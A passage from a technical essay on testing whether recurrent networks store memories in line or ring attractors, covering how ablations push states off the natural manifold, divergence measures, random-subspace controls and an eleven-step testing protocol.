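x_t = x_{t−1} − 0.01 sin(πx_{t−1}) + input

Its fixed points are the whole numbers, and only the even ones are stable. The drift is at most 0.01 per step, so after four inputs the total is wrong by at most 0.04. But after about 150 more steps without input, a stored 0.6 has fallen almost to 0 and a stored 1.4 has risen almost to 2, so over long delays the memory holds only a few distinct values instead of the continuous range it seemed to hold at first.

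Marraffa and colleagues, who objected to thresholds for slow points, define line attractors in a related way. They start from true fixed points and construct the attracting manifold that extends from the slow directions of those points. They then study the manifold and the flow along it, so they don't need to decide how slow a point must be to count as fixed.

Projecting out the line cannot separate these accounts. An exact attractor and a slow manifold hold the value in the same coordinate during a normal trial, and removing that coordinate erases it from both. Other interventions are more informative:

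| What holds the value | Place the state at many positions and wait | Delete each direction's self-connection | Change the weights slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact line attractor | Every position stays put | The value fades quickly | Slow drift appears |
| Slow manifold with a few stable points | Positions gather at those points | The value fades quickly | The drift changes slightly |
| One leaky mode | All positions shrink towards one point | The value fades faster | The rate of decay changes slightly |
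| Feedforward chain | The signal moves through the chain and disappears | Nothing changes | The signal changes slightly |

The network has to run for much longer than a normal trial to distinguish a single leaky mode from a slow manifold with several stable points. In the Yelp LSTM, whose slowest mode has a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, an experimenter could place the state at 20 positions along the line and run the network without input for 2,000 steps. A single leaky mode would shrink the distances between the positions to about 14% of their original size, whereas the manifold would bring some positions together and leave others far apart.

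## How ablation moves the state off its natural manifold

A trained network visits only a small part of its state space, its natural manifold, while it does its task. This manifold is usually wider than the attractor. In the Yelp GRU, for example, the states that follow "not" lie off the line attractor but are just as natural as those on it. An ablation or clamp replaces the network's state with one that the experimenter computed, which may lie outside the manifold. The task can then fail because the update does not work properly on such states, even if the altered direction had no part in the memory.

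### Why training leaves these states unconstrained

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training sequences. That error depends on the update F only at the states those sequences produce, so two networks can agree at all of those states and differ widely elsewhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which covers methods that explain a model by perturbing its inputs, describes a model's behaviour on inputs far from its training data as extrapolation. F also extrapolates when it receives an edited hidden state.

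In a feedforward network, an edit passes through the remaining layers once. In a recurrent network, it goes back into the same update:

1. The network computes a hidden state, and the experimenter removes a component of it.
2. The next update starts from the edited state. Its result may be unusual in directions that the experimenter never touched.
3. The next removal deletes only the part of the new state that lies in the chosen subspace. The other deviations remain, and the removal may add to them.

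For a 175-word review, this cycle runs 175 times. Whether the deviations build up depends on the local gain g, the factor by which one update multiplies a small displacement. If every cycle adds a displacement δ in the same direction, the total approaches

δ(1 + g + g² + …) = δ / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. The total is about 1.6δ when g is 0.36 and 10δ when g is 0.9. When g is 1.9 there is no limit, and five cycles already produce 26δ.

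### A ring attractor

Suppose a network stores an angle θ as a position on a circle. Its state is (x, y) = (r cos θ, r sin θ), and it changes over time according to

dr/dt = r(1 − r²), dθ/dt = 0

Every point on the circle of radius 1 is a fixed point. States off the circle move toward it without changing angle, so the network can hold any angle indefinitely.

An angle of 45° corresponds to the state (0.71, 0.71). Removing x leaves (0, 0.71), which is inside the ring at an angle of 90°. The radius then grows to 0.94 after one unit of time and 0.99 after two, and the state settles at (0, 1), where the intact network would be if it had stored 90°. The removal therefore produces a full-strength memory of the wrong angle, although an experimenter might expect it to weaken or erase the memory.

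Every angle between 0° and 180° becomes 90°, and every angle between 180° and 360° becomes 270°. The average error is 45°, compared with 90° for random guessing. The ring's dynamics have turned what was left into a new memory, so this error doesn't show that x holds half of the memory and that the other half is stored elsewhere.

Removing x at every step confines the state to the vertical axis, where

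dy/dt = y(1 − y²)

This equation has stable points at y = 1 and y = −1 and an unstable one at y = 0, so the ablated network is a two-state memory. It works well as a switch, but an experimenter can learn little from it about how the intact network stores a continuous angle.

Removing both coordinates also fails to produce a blank memory. It puts the state at (0, 0), which is the mean of the states on the ring but an unstable fixed point. A displacement of 0.01 grows to 0.5 in about four units of time, and the network then settles at an arbitrary angle on the ring, where every point represents some angle.

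Distance from the ring is also a poor predictor of lasting error. Removing x moves the state by 0.71 and leaves it 0.29 from the ring, with a lasting error of 45°. Pushing the state the same distance straight towards the centre leaves it 0.71 from the ring, but it then returns to its original angle of 45°.

### A change in local gain

A single unit can show how an edit changes a network's stability. Let

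h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + d)

where d is the input from the rest of the network. The quantity in brackets is the pre-activation, a, and the local gain is 2(1 − tanh² a). With d = −0.31, the unit can rest at h = 0.91, where a = 1.5 and the gain is about 0.36. A disturbance of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0005 in three steps.

Suppose removing a component elsewhere in the network lowers this unit's pre-activation to 0.2 for one step, so its output drops to 0.20. The gain there is about 1.9, and if it stayed at that value, the same disturbance would grow to 0.07 in three steps. Even if d returns to −0.31 immediately, the next five outputs are 0.08, −0.14, −0.53, −0.88 and −0.97. The unit has switched to its other stable state, near −0.98, and now stores the opposite sign.

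If the edit had left the output above a threshold of about 0.32, the unit would have returned to 0.91. A slightly larger removal can therefore make the unit reverse completely instead of recovering.

In a vanilla tanh network, row i of the recurrent Jacobian is row i of the weight matrix multiplied by 1 − tanh² aᵢ, where aᵢ is the pre-activation of unit i. Any edit that changes the pre-activations changes the Jacobian, so removing a right eigenvector can also shift the other eigenvalues, unlike in a linear network.

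### Negative activities, gates and distant centres

ReLU units never output negative values, but projecting out a direction can make their values negative. For example, setting the component of the state (2, 1, 0) along (1, 1, 1)/√3 to zero subtracts the average activity from each unit and leaves (1, 0, −1). If the third unit normally inhibits another unit through a weight of −2, its value of −1 now excites that unit by 2. Resetting the negative value to zero gives (1, 0, 0), which has a component of 0.58 along the removed direction.

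Gated networks have another weakness. A GRU updates each unit as

h_t = (1 − z_t)h_{t−1} + z_t g_t

where g_t is new content and the gate z_t is a sigmoid function of a weighted sum of the input and the previous state. Suppose the weighted sum is normally −4 for a unit that stores a value. Then z is 0.018, and the unit keeps 98% of its old value per step. If a removal elsewhere raises the sum to 0, z becomes 0.5 and only 3% of the old value survives five steps. The memory disappears although the experimenter did not remove any of the directions that stored it. An LSTM's forget gate can fail in the same way.

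A badly chosen centre c makes such failures more likely. If the coordinate from the earlier example, which ranged from 4 to 10 with a mean of 7, enters the gate's weighted sum with a weight of −0.5, projecting it out about the mean leaves the sum at −4. Projecting it out about the origin raises the sum to −0.5, and only 9% of the stored value remains after five steps. The mean is the better centre in this example, but on the ring the mean is the unstable point.

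### How often interventions leave the manifold

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general. They call an edited state divergent if it lies outside the natural distribution, and prove that common edits produce such states.

Their simplest case is a disc of natural states with radius R. An experimenter combines the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another. If the two states are at (R, 0) and (0, R) relative to the disc's centre, the combination is (R, R), which is about 1.41R from the centre and outside the disc. On the ring attractor, this swap combines a memory of 0° with a memory of 90°, and the result settles at 45°, which was not stored in either trial.

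The general theorem is that swaps always stay inside the natural region only if that region is a Cartesian product, meaning that the possible values of each coordinate do not depend on the others. Clamping a line attractor is therefore safe only if the rest of the state has the same possible values at every position along the line. A straight line with independent noise around it meets this condition, but a curved line doesn't.

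Grant and colleagues also measured how far edited states diverge from natural ones in language models based on Llama. They tested three methods: adding the difference between two groups' mean activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction (which builds each activation from a small number of learned features), and swapping learned subspaces between inputs. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one set of points must move to match another. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural states was greater than the baseline distance between samples of natural states. They stress that this does not make the methods or their conclusions invalid.

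When nearly all natural states point in almost the same direction, a high cosine similarity between edited and original activations is weak evidence that the edit preserved the details that matter. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes steering, patching and noise in the language model Gemma 3. The edited activations had cosine similarities above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. But natural activations from different trials typically had cosine similarities of at least 0.997 to one another.

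### Harmless divergence

Leaving the manifold need not affect the result. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

and the layer's output is unchanged. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any later computation ψ. The behavioural null space contains every v for which ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) at all the states under consideration. They also describe subspaces where only the sign of a value affects the output, so that an edit can create an unnatural combination of values without consequences as long as the sign stays the same.

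A recurrent network needs a stricter condition, because a displacement that the readout ignores now may reach it later. In a linear network with readout w and recurrent Jacobian J, v is harmless to the output only if

w·Jᵏv = 0

for k = 0 and for every later step at which the experimenter reads the output. In the two-unit network used earlier to compare orthogonal and oblique removal, for example, the displacement (0, 1) has no immediate effect on the output but eventually adds 2 to it.

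*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* may contain an example of harmless divergence in recurrent networks. Randomising the directions least related to the maze agents' route probably created unnatural states, but it did not slow the agents down.

Grant and colleagues emphasise that whether an edit is harmless depends on the claim being made. An edit that leaves the final output unchanged can still alter the intermediate steps, which matters if the claim is about those steps. For a line attractor, an edit may be harmless if the claim is that the output depends on the line, but not if the claim is about what holds the state on the line.

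### Pernicious divergence

Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after an edit. Such an edit can mislead the experimenter by producing the result they predicted.

Grant and colleagues demonstrate this with three ReLU units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. There are two natural states in each class. The experimenter adds the difference between the class means to each class B state, hoping to turn it into class A:

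| State | Outputs of the three units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, first natural state | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second natural state | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both natural states | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first state after the edit | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second state after the edit | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but one works only through the third unit, which no natural state activates. An experimenter who looked only at the score would mistake its success for evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

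When Grant and colleagues moved the edited state to the nearest point between the natural class A states, the third unit became inactive and the score returned to zero. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the change. But the projected state is the mean of class A, which the network does not classify as class A either. An average of natural states may itself be unnatural, as it is on the ring.

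An edit can also cause a dormant change, which has no effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the edited network answers A until a separate context value exceeds 0.75, and then switches to a third class, C. Without the edit, the network never answers C while that value is below 1.

In a recurrent network, the effect of an edit can depend on later inputs. For example, an edit that pushed the Yelp GRU's state into the modifier subspace would hardly change the output at first but could reverse the effect of the next "good".

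### Searches that find hidden pathways

A search for effective edits may favour those that work through hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then searched for directions where swapping the contents between prompts would change the model's answer. On a task about gendered pronouns, when the pathways involved units leaving their usual range, 81–100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted pathways.

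These pathways were artificial. Liu and Chen found few signs of a similar problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successes depended on units outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task, but only when they kept the search from using the directions most likely to contain the real mechanism. Their check can miss pathways that combine ordinary unit values in unusual ways, so the low figures do not rule out hidden pathways.

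The risk should also apply to recurrent networks when researchers optimise a subspace for its effect. Saha and colleagues, for example, found their 15-dimensional motion subspace through such a search. Its selective effect is useful evidence, but a search that rewards selective damage could succeed by pushing the network into states it never normally visits.

### A training loss that reduces divergence

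Grant and colleagues propose adding a counterfactual latent loss to the search for a subspace. The network's weights stay fixed, and the search learns only how to divide the state into parts. For each edit, the experimenter collects natural states that already have the intended values and averages them to give a target, h_CL. The loss for an edited state ĥ is

L = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

which is smallest when the edited state matches the target. The search minimises this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, together with the usual loss for producing the wrong output. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight reduced divergence without reducing the accuracy of the edits.

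A modified version applies the loss only within the subspaces that affect the output. Grant and colleagues tested it on a small feedforward classifier with ten classes and 18 input dimensions, only two of which mattered. Training the search on this loss alone reduced the earth mover's distance along those two dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%.

They also trained the search on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 searches, greater divergence in training predicted lower accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73). Each 0.1 increase in the distance was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points. This suggests that reducing divergence has practical value, although the setting is very simple.

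None of these experiments used a recurrent network. The definitions and the theorem about swaps apply to any state vector, but the tests do not show how an edited state changes over many updates. The loss also reduces all divergence, whether harmless or pernicious, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The loss suits clamping to a particular value better than removal, because natural states with that value can supply the target, while a ring has no natural state that can serve as the target for an erased angle.

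### Edits that follow the manifold

Another approach is to restrict the edit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a language model that tracks how many characters a line of text contains. The researchers removed the subspace that holds this count and compared the result with removing a random subspace of the same size. They then made a more precise edit by subtracting the mean activation for the current count and adding the mean for another. This moves the state from one place the model uses to another, whereas removal may leave it somewhere in between. They also warn that the subspace may contain other features, which removal would delete too.

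Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, adapt concept removal to a curved manifold. They train a classifier to detect a concept and calculate the direction that would weaken the classifier's prediction. Before editing a state, they find its nearest natural neighbours and use principal component analysis to estimate the directions in which natural states vary nearby. They keep only the part of the edit that lies in those directions, limit its size to a fraction of the distance to the neighbours, and repeat from the new position.

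Across 119 settings in language and vision, adding these steps to existing removal methods generally removed more of the concept with a similar loss of other information. But Avitan and colleagues measured this with classifiers trained on the edited states, and their settings do not include recurrent networks. An edit that preserves most decodable information could still disturb a network that runs for another hundred time steps.

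Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared moving a network's representations along straight paths with moving them along a fitted curve. In a language model that represents the days of the week as a loop, moving around the loop shifted the answer through neighbouring days, while cutting straight across it made the answer jump between non-adjacent days. On average across four tasks, the curved paths kept the model's outputs about 2.8 times closer to its natural outputs than the straight paths did. The study also includes a GRU that predicts video frames, but the researchers edited the image encoder's output, not the GRU's hidden state.

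In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a 192-unit recurrent model to predict the motion of two colliding objects. The training data included trajectories in which one object's velocity suddenly changed, so the model had learned to continue from such changes. They compared hidden states with and without the velocity change and found four directions that captured enough of the difference for a single edit in those directions to make the model follow the intended new trajectory for 12 steps without further input or correction.

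The edit was made along the four directions, but its effect spread quickly into the rest of the hidden state, so those directions did not hold the whole memory. Clamping them at every step could have prevented the adjustments that kept the trajectory plausible. A similar edit to an object's position failed the researchers' specificity tests, so a method that works for one variable may not work for another in the same network.

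To follow the manifold, the experimenter has to estimate where it is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a similar point about inputs, where keeping perturbations realistic usually requires an additional model that itself needs checking. Staying on the manifold also doesn't guarantee erasure. If an experimenter slides the ring attractor's state along the ring from 45° until x is zero, the state arrives at 90°, which is the same false memory that removal produced.

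### What off-manifold behaviour can reveal

There is good reason to leave the manifold deliberately, because an experiment limited to natural states would miss two kinds of evidence. An attractor draws in nearby states, but an experimenter can observe this only if the state leaves the attractor. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (2022) describes the return after a small displacement as a crucial feature of attractor dynamics. Grant and colleagues also note that a researcher may want to edit directions thought to be irrelevant to test whether they are irrelevant.

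This argument is strongest for displacements about as small as those that noise or ordinary inputs produce, because training has some influence over how the network responds to them. After a large displacement, the response may depend mostly on the architecture and initial weights, and another network that does the task equally well could respond differently. A failure then shows that this particular network cannot tolerate the edit, but it is not evidence about where the network stores its memory.

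After x is removed, the ring attractor pulls the state back but does not restore its angle. To test the memory, the experimenter therefore has to check where on the ring the state ends up.

Partial removal can provide some of the same evidence with less disruption. Multiplying x by 0.9 once on the ring changes the stored angle from 45° to 48°, and multiplying by 0.5 changes it to 63°. The smaller edit shows that x helps determine the angle while leaving the state's radius at 0.95, close to the ring. Torre and colleagues also tested intermediate multipliers on their kick neurons, not only 0 and 2.

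## Controls, and what a result does and does not show

A network can fail a task after an ablation because the removed directions held the memory or because the edit disrupted its dynamics. Experimenters distinguish these explanations with controls that vary the directions removed, the size or timing of the edit, or the ability tested.

### Random subspaces

The usual control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which removes a linguistic property from a language model to test whether the model uses it, concludes that the targeted directions matter to the task if removing them does more damage than the random removal. Otherwise, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property.

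Comparing an ablation with the removal of random directions can overturn a result. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares three methods for removing a property from a model's representations. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a series of linear classifiers and removes the direction that each one uses. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the main task more than INLP did. This did not happen with mean projection, which removes the direction between class averages, or with LEACE, which makes the smallest edit that hides the property from every linear classifier.

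When an attractor has only one to three dimensions, a random subspace of the same dimension may hold too little variance to be a fair control. A random k-dimensional subspace of an N-unit network holds k/N of the variance on average, however the variance is distributed. For three dimensions in a 256-unit network, that is about 1.2%, and fewer than one in 100 such subspaces would hold more than 4.5%.

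If the attractor's three main directions hold 90% of the variance and the control removes 1.17%, the two edits differ greatly in size. The typical distance a removal moves the state grows with the square root of the variance removed, so removing the attractor directions once, about the mean, moves the state √(0.90/0.0117) ≈ 8.8 times as far as the control does. The control then shows that a small edit is harmless, but it doesn't test an edit as large as the attractor removal.

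Drawing more random subspaces makes a lucky result less likely but does not fix this mismatch. If the targeted directions were no different from random ones, they would do more damage than each of m random draws with probability 1/(m + 1), which is one in six for five draws and one in 100 for 99.

### Matching the size of the edit

One remedy is to compare U with other directions that hold the same variance. This works for a low-variance subspace but not for a dominant attractor. If U holds 90% of the variance, the other 253 dimensions together hold only 10%, so no subspace perpendicular to U can match its variance.

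In the Yelp experiment, the mismatch is probably much smaller than it would be for the line attractor, because the modifier transients lie outside the top two principal components. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo do not report how much variance the modifier subspace holds. If it held 5% of the variance in a 256-unit network, removing it would move the state about twice as far as removing a random three-dimensional subspace.

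An average over all time steps can still mislead because the transients are brief. Suppose a modifier displaces the state by 1 on one step in 20 and by 0 on the others. The mean squared displacement is 0.05, so a control matched on variance might move the state by 0.22 at every step and never by 1. A fairer control would match the displacement on the steps just after a modifier.

For a dominant attractor, the experimenter can instead match distance by recording how far a single removal moves the state, then pushing the intact network equally far in a random direction. The push should have no component along the left eigenvector of the slow mode, or it will write to the memory. In 256 dimensions, a random push typically has a component of about 1/16 of its length along any given axis. If the experimenter repeated the same push at all 175 steps of a review without removing this component, a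 perfect integrator would accumulate about 11 times the length of one push.

A push moves the state without deleting anything, so it tests only whether a displacement of that size breaks the network. The result also depends on the direction of the push. On the ring attractor, a push towards the centre left the stored angle unchanged, while a removal that moved the state equally far changed the angle by 45°.

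The experimenter can also shrink the ablation until each step moves the state no further, on average, than removing the random subspace once would. In the 90% example, this means removing about 11% of the attractor coordinate at each step. Only 0.886²⁰, or about 9%, of a stored total then survives 20 steps. If the network keeps its total on the line, these small ablations should erase the early words' contribution, and equally small edits elsewhere should not.

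### Graded removal

Varying the leak is a more demanding test. If each step removes a fraction α of the coordinate, an ideal line attractor should give an input from k steps ago a weight of (1 − α)^k. After 50 steps, that weight is 61% for α = 0.01 and 8% for α = 0.05. Regressing the output on the inputs estimates the actual weights.

Broken dynamics often produce a threshold instead. In the tanh unit described earlier, the unit could recover from a small removal, but a slightly larger one reversed it. Accuracy can also drop suddenly when a shrinking output changes sign, so the experimenter should measure the output itself.

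In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan multiplied the outputs of eight individual units by a range of factors, including 0.30 and 2.25, and measured where the agent first stopped. They also compared the chosen units with random ones, averaging the random results over five seeds. A stopping place that shifts with the factor is better evidence that units have a specific role than a complete failure when their outputs are set to zero.

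Ablation can also be graded by removing more and more directions. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo ranked the modes in the toy language and removed them cumulatively. Removing the first mode or pair produced nearly all of the effect. If the damage had grown evenly with each mode removed, it would have been harder to attribute the effect to any one of them.

### A single removal followed by recovery

Removing the coordinate once and then letting the network run normally tests whether the network can still integrate. For example, if an integrator receives four inputs in sequence, the experimenter removes the stored total after the second, lets the state settle, and presents the remaining two. The experimenter then estimates the weight of each input on the output.

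| Weights of the first two inputs | Weights of the last two inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | The removal erased the total, and integration still works |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 1, 1 | Part of the total survived elsewhere or flowed back to the line |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | The whole total survived elsewhere |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | The network can no longer integrate, or its readout no longer works |

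Two-class accuracy could be near chance in both the first and last rows if the early inputs determine most answers. The two cases differ in the weights on the later inputs.

The experimenter should also check for a constant shift in the output, because a network can return to states it normally visits and still store the wrong value, as the ring attractor did.

### Selective deficits

An edit that removes one ability and preserves another is unlikely to have broken the whole network. This selectivity is the best feature of the Yelp experiment, where the GRU lost its handling of context but still integrated positive and negative words.

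General damage can also impair one ability more than another, if that ability is more fragile. When Hawes and Nolan rebuilt the recurrent weights of their maze agent from the 16 strongest modes, the agent earned the maximum reward on cued trials but only part of it on uncued trials. Uncued trials demand more of the network because no signal marks the reward zone, so truncation impaired them more even though it does not specifically target memory.

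A second edit with the opposite effect would rule out the explanation that an edit impairs one ability merely because that ability is harder. In the Yelp GRU, projecting out the line should destroy long-term integration but preserve the immediate difference between the effects of "good" and "not good". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo have shown the opposite effect with a different edit.

### Restoring the coordinate

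*Amnesic Probing* includes another control, which restores the removed property by appending explicit features of it to the representation. If performance recovers, the missing information probably caused the earlier drop. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, performance recovered better after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP in all three cases, which suggests that INLP did more collateral damage.

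If the readout points along the attractor, restoring the correct coordinate just before the readout will repair the output even if the rest of the state is badly damaged. A better test removes the coordinate during the first 80 words of a review, restores its value from an intact run on the same words, and then runs the network on the rest of the review. If the later outputs match those of the intact run, the removal caused little lasting damage outside U.

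If the edit had already switched a unit to its other stable state, as in the tanh example, restoring the removed coordinate would not switch the unit back, so the later outputs might not match.

### Distance from visited states

The experimenter can also measure directly how unusual an edited state is. Checking that each unit stays within its normal range is easy, but it can miss unusual combinations of values. Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.99. At the state (2, −2), each unit is only two standard deviations from its mean, but units this correlated almost never take such large values with opposite signs.

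The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

D = √[(h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)]

where μ is the mean state and C is the covariance matrix. D is 2 for the state (2, 2) but 28 for (2, −2). This measure has its own blind spot. The centre of a ring attractor is the mean of the natural states, so D is 0 there, although the network never visits it. The distance to the nearest natural state, which is 1 for a ring of radius 1, exposes the problem. Both measures need a baseline from natural states that the experimenter did not use to compute them.

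Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in language models and tested whether such distance measures could identify edits that produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. Nearest-neighbour distance and a local version of principal component analysis scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task and never above 0.62 on any task. On the gender task, edits that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than edits that did not.

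Liu and Chen's causal check worked better. They reran each edited model with every later unit clamped to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed units outside their ranges.

They also built pathways that spread their effect over 128 units and kept each unit within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural. The score then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting the later activity onto nearby natural states beforehand raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in some settings but left it near chance in others. A combination can therefore be unnatural even when every unit is within its natural range, and no current test detects every such case.

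These results concern successful edits to language models, but something similar could help explain a failed ablation in a recurrent network. If holding the other units within their natural ranges after the edit restores performance, out-of-range activity probably caused the failure.

### The checks on the track agent

Hawes and Nolan checked for abnormal activity after clamping component 6 of their track agent, the edit that cut uncued performance by 93%. The trajectory stayed on the original manifold, and single-unit firing rates stayed within their usual range. For comparison, they multiplied all the recurrent weights by 1.1, which reduced reward to 12.8% and drove the activity far outside the manifold.

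The comparison shows that their check can detect a gross failure, and it makes runaway activity an unlikely explanation for the effect of component 6. But it provides little evidence that the check would detect milder failures, because scaling the weights by 1.1 is a severe edit. In a ReLU network, this multiplies the recurrent Jacobian by 1.1 as long as the same units stay active. An eigenvalue of 1 becomes 1.1, and a displacement along that mode grows 117-fold in 50 steps. Testing smaller factors, such as 1.001 and 1.01, would show how large a departure must be for the check to detect it.

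The joint state could also be abnormal even if every unit stays within its normal range. Suppose component 6 is normally +2 near the reward zone and −1 elsewhere. Zero is within its range, but component 6 is never zero near the zone. If the manifold check used only the leading components, which define the agent's loop of locations, it would miss this. Comparing clamped states with natural states from the same location, across all components, would test for it.

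Hawes and Nolan show these checks only for component 6. When they clamped component 5 at zero, the simulation failed, so they left that point out of the plot and said so in the legend. They do not explain the failure. Activity in ReLU units has no upper limit and may have grown uncontrollably, or the agent may have stopped completing trials.

Component 5 was also at zero in the run that kept only the first four components, and the agent could still track its location, so a value of zero does not by itself prevent tracking. The outcome depended on whether the later components were free to vary or held at their means, which is further evidence that the experimenter has to consider the joint state.

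A failed simulation should have its own category in the results. Counting it as zero reward would suggest that the task needs component 5, and omitting it would make clamping look safer than it is.

### When the task survives

If the output does not change, the network may not use the attractor. But it is also possible that the edit did not affect the attractor, that U is wrong or incomplete, or that the network has another mechanism that can produce the same output.

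The experimenter can rule out a faulty edit by running the same code on a hand-built integrator whose memory is known to lie along the line. The experimenter can then train a new decoder on the edited states of the real network, several steps after the removal. If the decoder can still recover the total, that information survives outside U. The network may not use this information, so the next step is to remove the decoder's direction as well.

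Removing components together can reveal a backup that removing them one at a time does not. When the readout averages two copies of the total, as in the earlier example, removing either copy preserves the sign of the output, but removing both makes the output 0.

Removing enough directions will eventually make any network fail the task. Each additional direction makes the edit larger, so the random control must remove more directions too. INLP adds directions in much the same way and performs poorly against random removal, so this method may have the same problem.

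### When one network needs the attractor

Even a perfect ablation shows only what one network needs, because another network may solve the same task differently. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks of 1,000 units each on a single memory task. Each network received noisy signals representing two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1 and each followed by a delay, and had to report their sum. To identify the mechanism, the researchers stopped the trial at the end of a delay and let the network run without input.

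| Mechanism | Networks | Share | What the state does without input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | 46% | Stays at a fixed point that holds the memory |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 | 35% | Drifts slowly to a fixed point that does not hold the memory |
| Limit cycle | 182 | 12% | Approaches a repeating loop |
| Mixed | 105 | 7% | Approaches a fixed point or a loop, depending on the stimulus |

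Freezing the whole hidden state during the delay should hardly affect a direct network, whose state is already still. In an indirect network, it would stop the usual drift, so the network would be in an unusual state when the next digit arrived.

The share of networks using each mechanism depends on the training settings as well as the task. For example, large feedback weights favoured direct fixed points, while smaller ones favoured the indirect and limit-cycle mechanisms. An experimenter who trained networks with only one setting could easily conclude that the mechanism it favoured was the only one.

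Agreement among many networks does not settle the question either. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 standard networks on context-dependent integration, using ten seeds at each of four initialisation scales, and all 40 used line attractors. This suggests, with 95% confidence, that at most about 7% of networks trained in the same way would do anything else.

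Qian and Pehlevan then changed the training. They gave a new network a penalty,

L′ = L + λS

where L is the ordinary task error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. S measures how well the new network's activity linearly predicts that of a standard network, after removing the part of each that affects the output. The penalty therefore discourages the standard solution without preventing the network from producing the right answer. They could repeat the process by penalising similarity to both earlier networks.

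The first alternative network integrated its inputs using oscillating activity and had no line attractor. The method also found alternatives on two memory tasks. In one, standard networks store three bits at eight stable fixed points, but the first alternative had no stable fixed points at those outputs. In the other, standard networks store an angle on a ring of fixed points, but the alternative stored it in a pattern that rotated during the delay. A direction fitted at one moment of that delay could therefore be the wrong one to remove a few steps later.

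Standard networks usually performed better under the training conditions, and the alternative three-bit networks made slight but visible errors. Some alternatives did better in difficult conditions, such as a long memory period with heavy noise. These tasks therefore do not strictly require attractors, although the highest accuracy under the training conditions may require them.

Similarly, on the Yelp task, the GRU's accuracy fell from nearly 96% to roughly 92% without its modifier subspace, but Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also trained a vanilla network that had no clear modifier subspace and still scored 92.96%. The GRU needs that subspace to reach its full accuracy, but a network can classify most reviews correctly without one.

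### A testing protocol

The steps below start with quick checks whose results can invalidate later ones. They are described for a suspected line attractor but also apply to a plane.

1. **Write down the prediction.** For example, erasing the total after word 80 should leave an output that depends only on the later words. This prevents any drop in accuracy from counting as confirmation.
2. **Test the code on a hand-built integrator.** In the trained network, confirm that the edit sets the coordinate to the intended value and that the next update receives the edited state. This separates a genuine null result from a faulty edit.
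3. **Find U on one set of trials and test it on another.** Compare the direction of the fixed points with the left and right eigenvectors. This guards against a direction that fits one dataset by chance or that only correlates with the memory.
4. **Remove the coordinate once, let the state settle, and present new inputs.** Estimate the weight of each input on the output. This separates a lost memory from a lost ability to integrate.
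5. **Remove the coordinate from the recurrent path only.** Send the unedited state to the readout. This separates damage to the memory from damage to the readout.
6. **Repeat with a small leak at several strengths.** Compare the measured weights with (1 − α)^k. This separates a predictable loss of memory from a sudden breakdown.
7. **Run the size controls.** Use at least 99 random subspaces, along with random pushes that match the distance moved and avoid the left eigenvector. This tests whether any edit of that size would do the same damage.
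8. **Measure the distance from visited states after every later update.** Compare it with held-out natural states and with runs broken to different degrees, and report simulations that fail. This helps to identify failures caused by abnormal activity.
9. **Restore the coordinate partway through the trial.** Use the value from an intact run and let the network continue. This separates the loss of one coordinate from lasting damage to the rest of the state.
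10. **Test a second ability, and look for an edit with the opposite effect.** This separates a specific deficit from general damage that affects the harder ability first.
11. **If the task survives, decode the total from the edited states and remove the surviving copy too.** Enlarge the random control to match. This separates a backup from an attractor that the network does not use.
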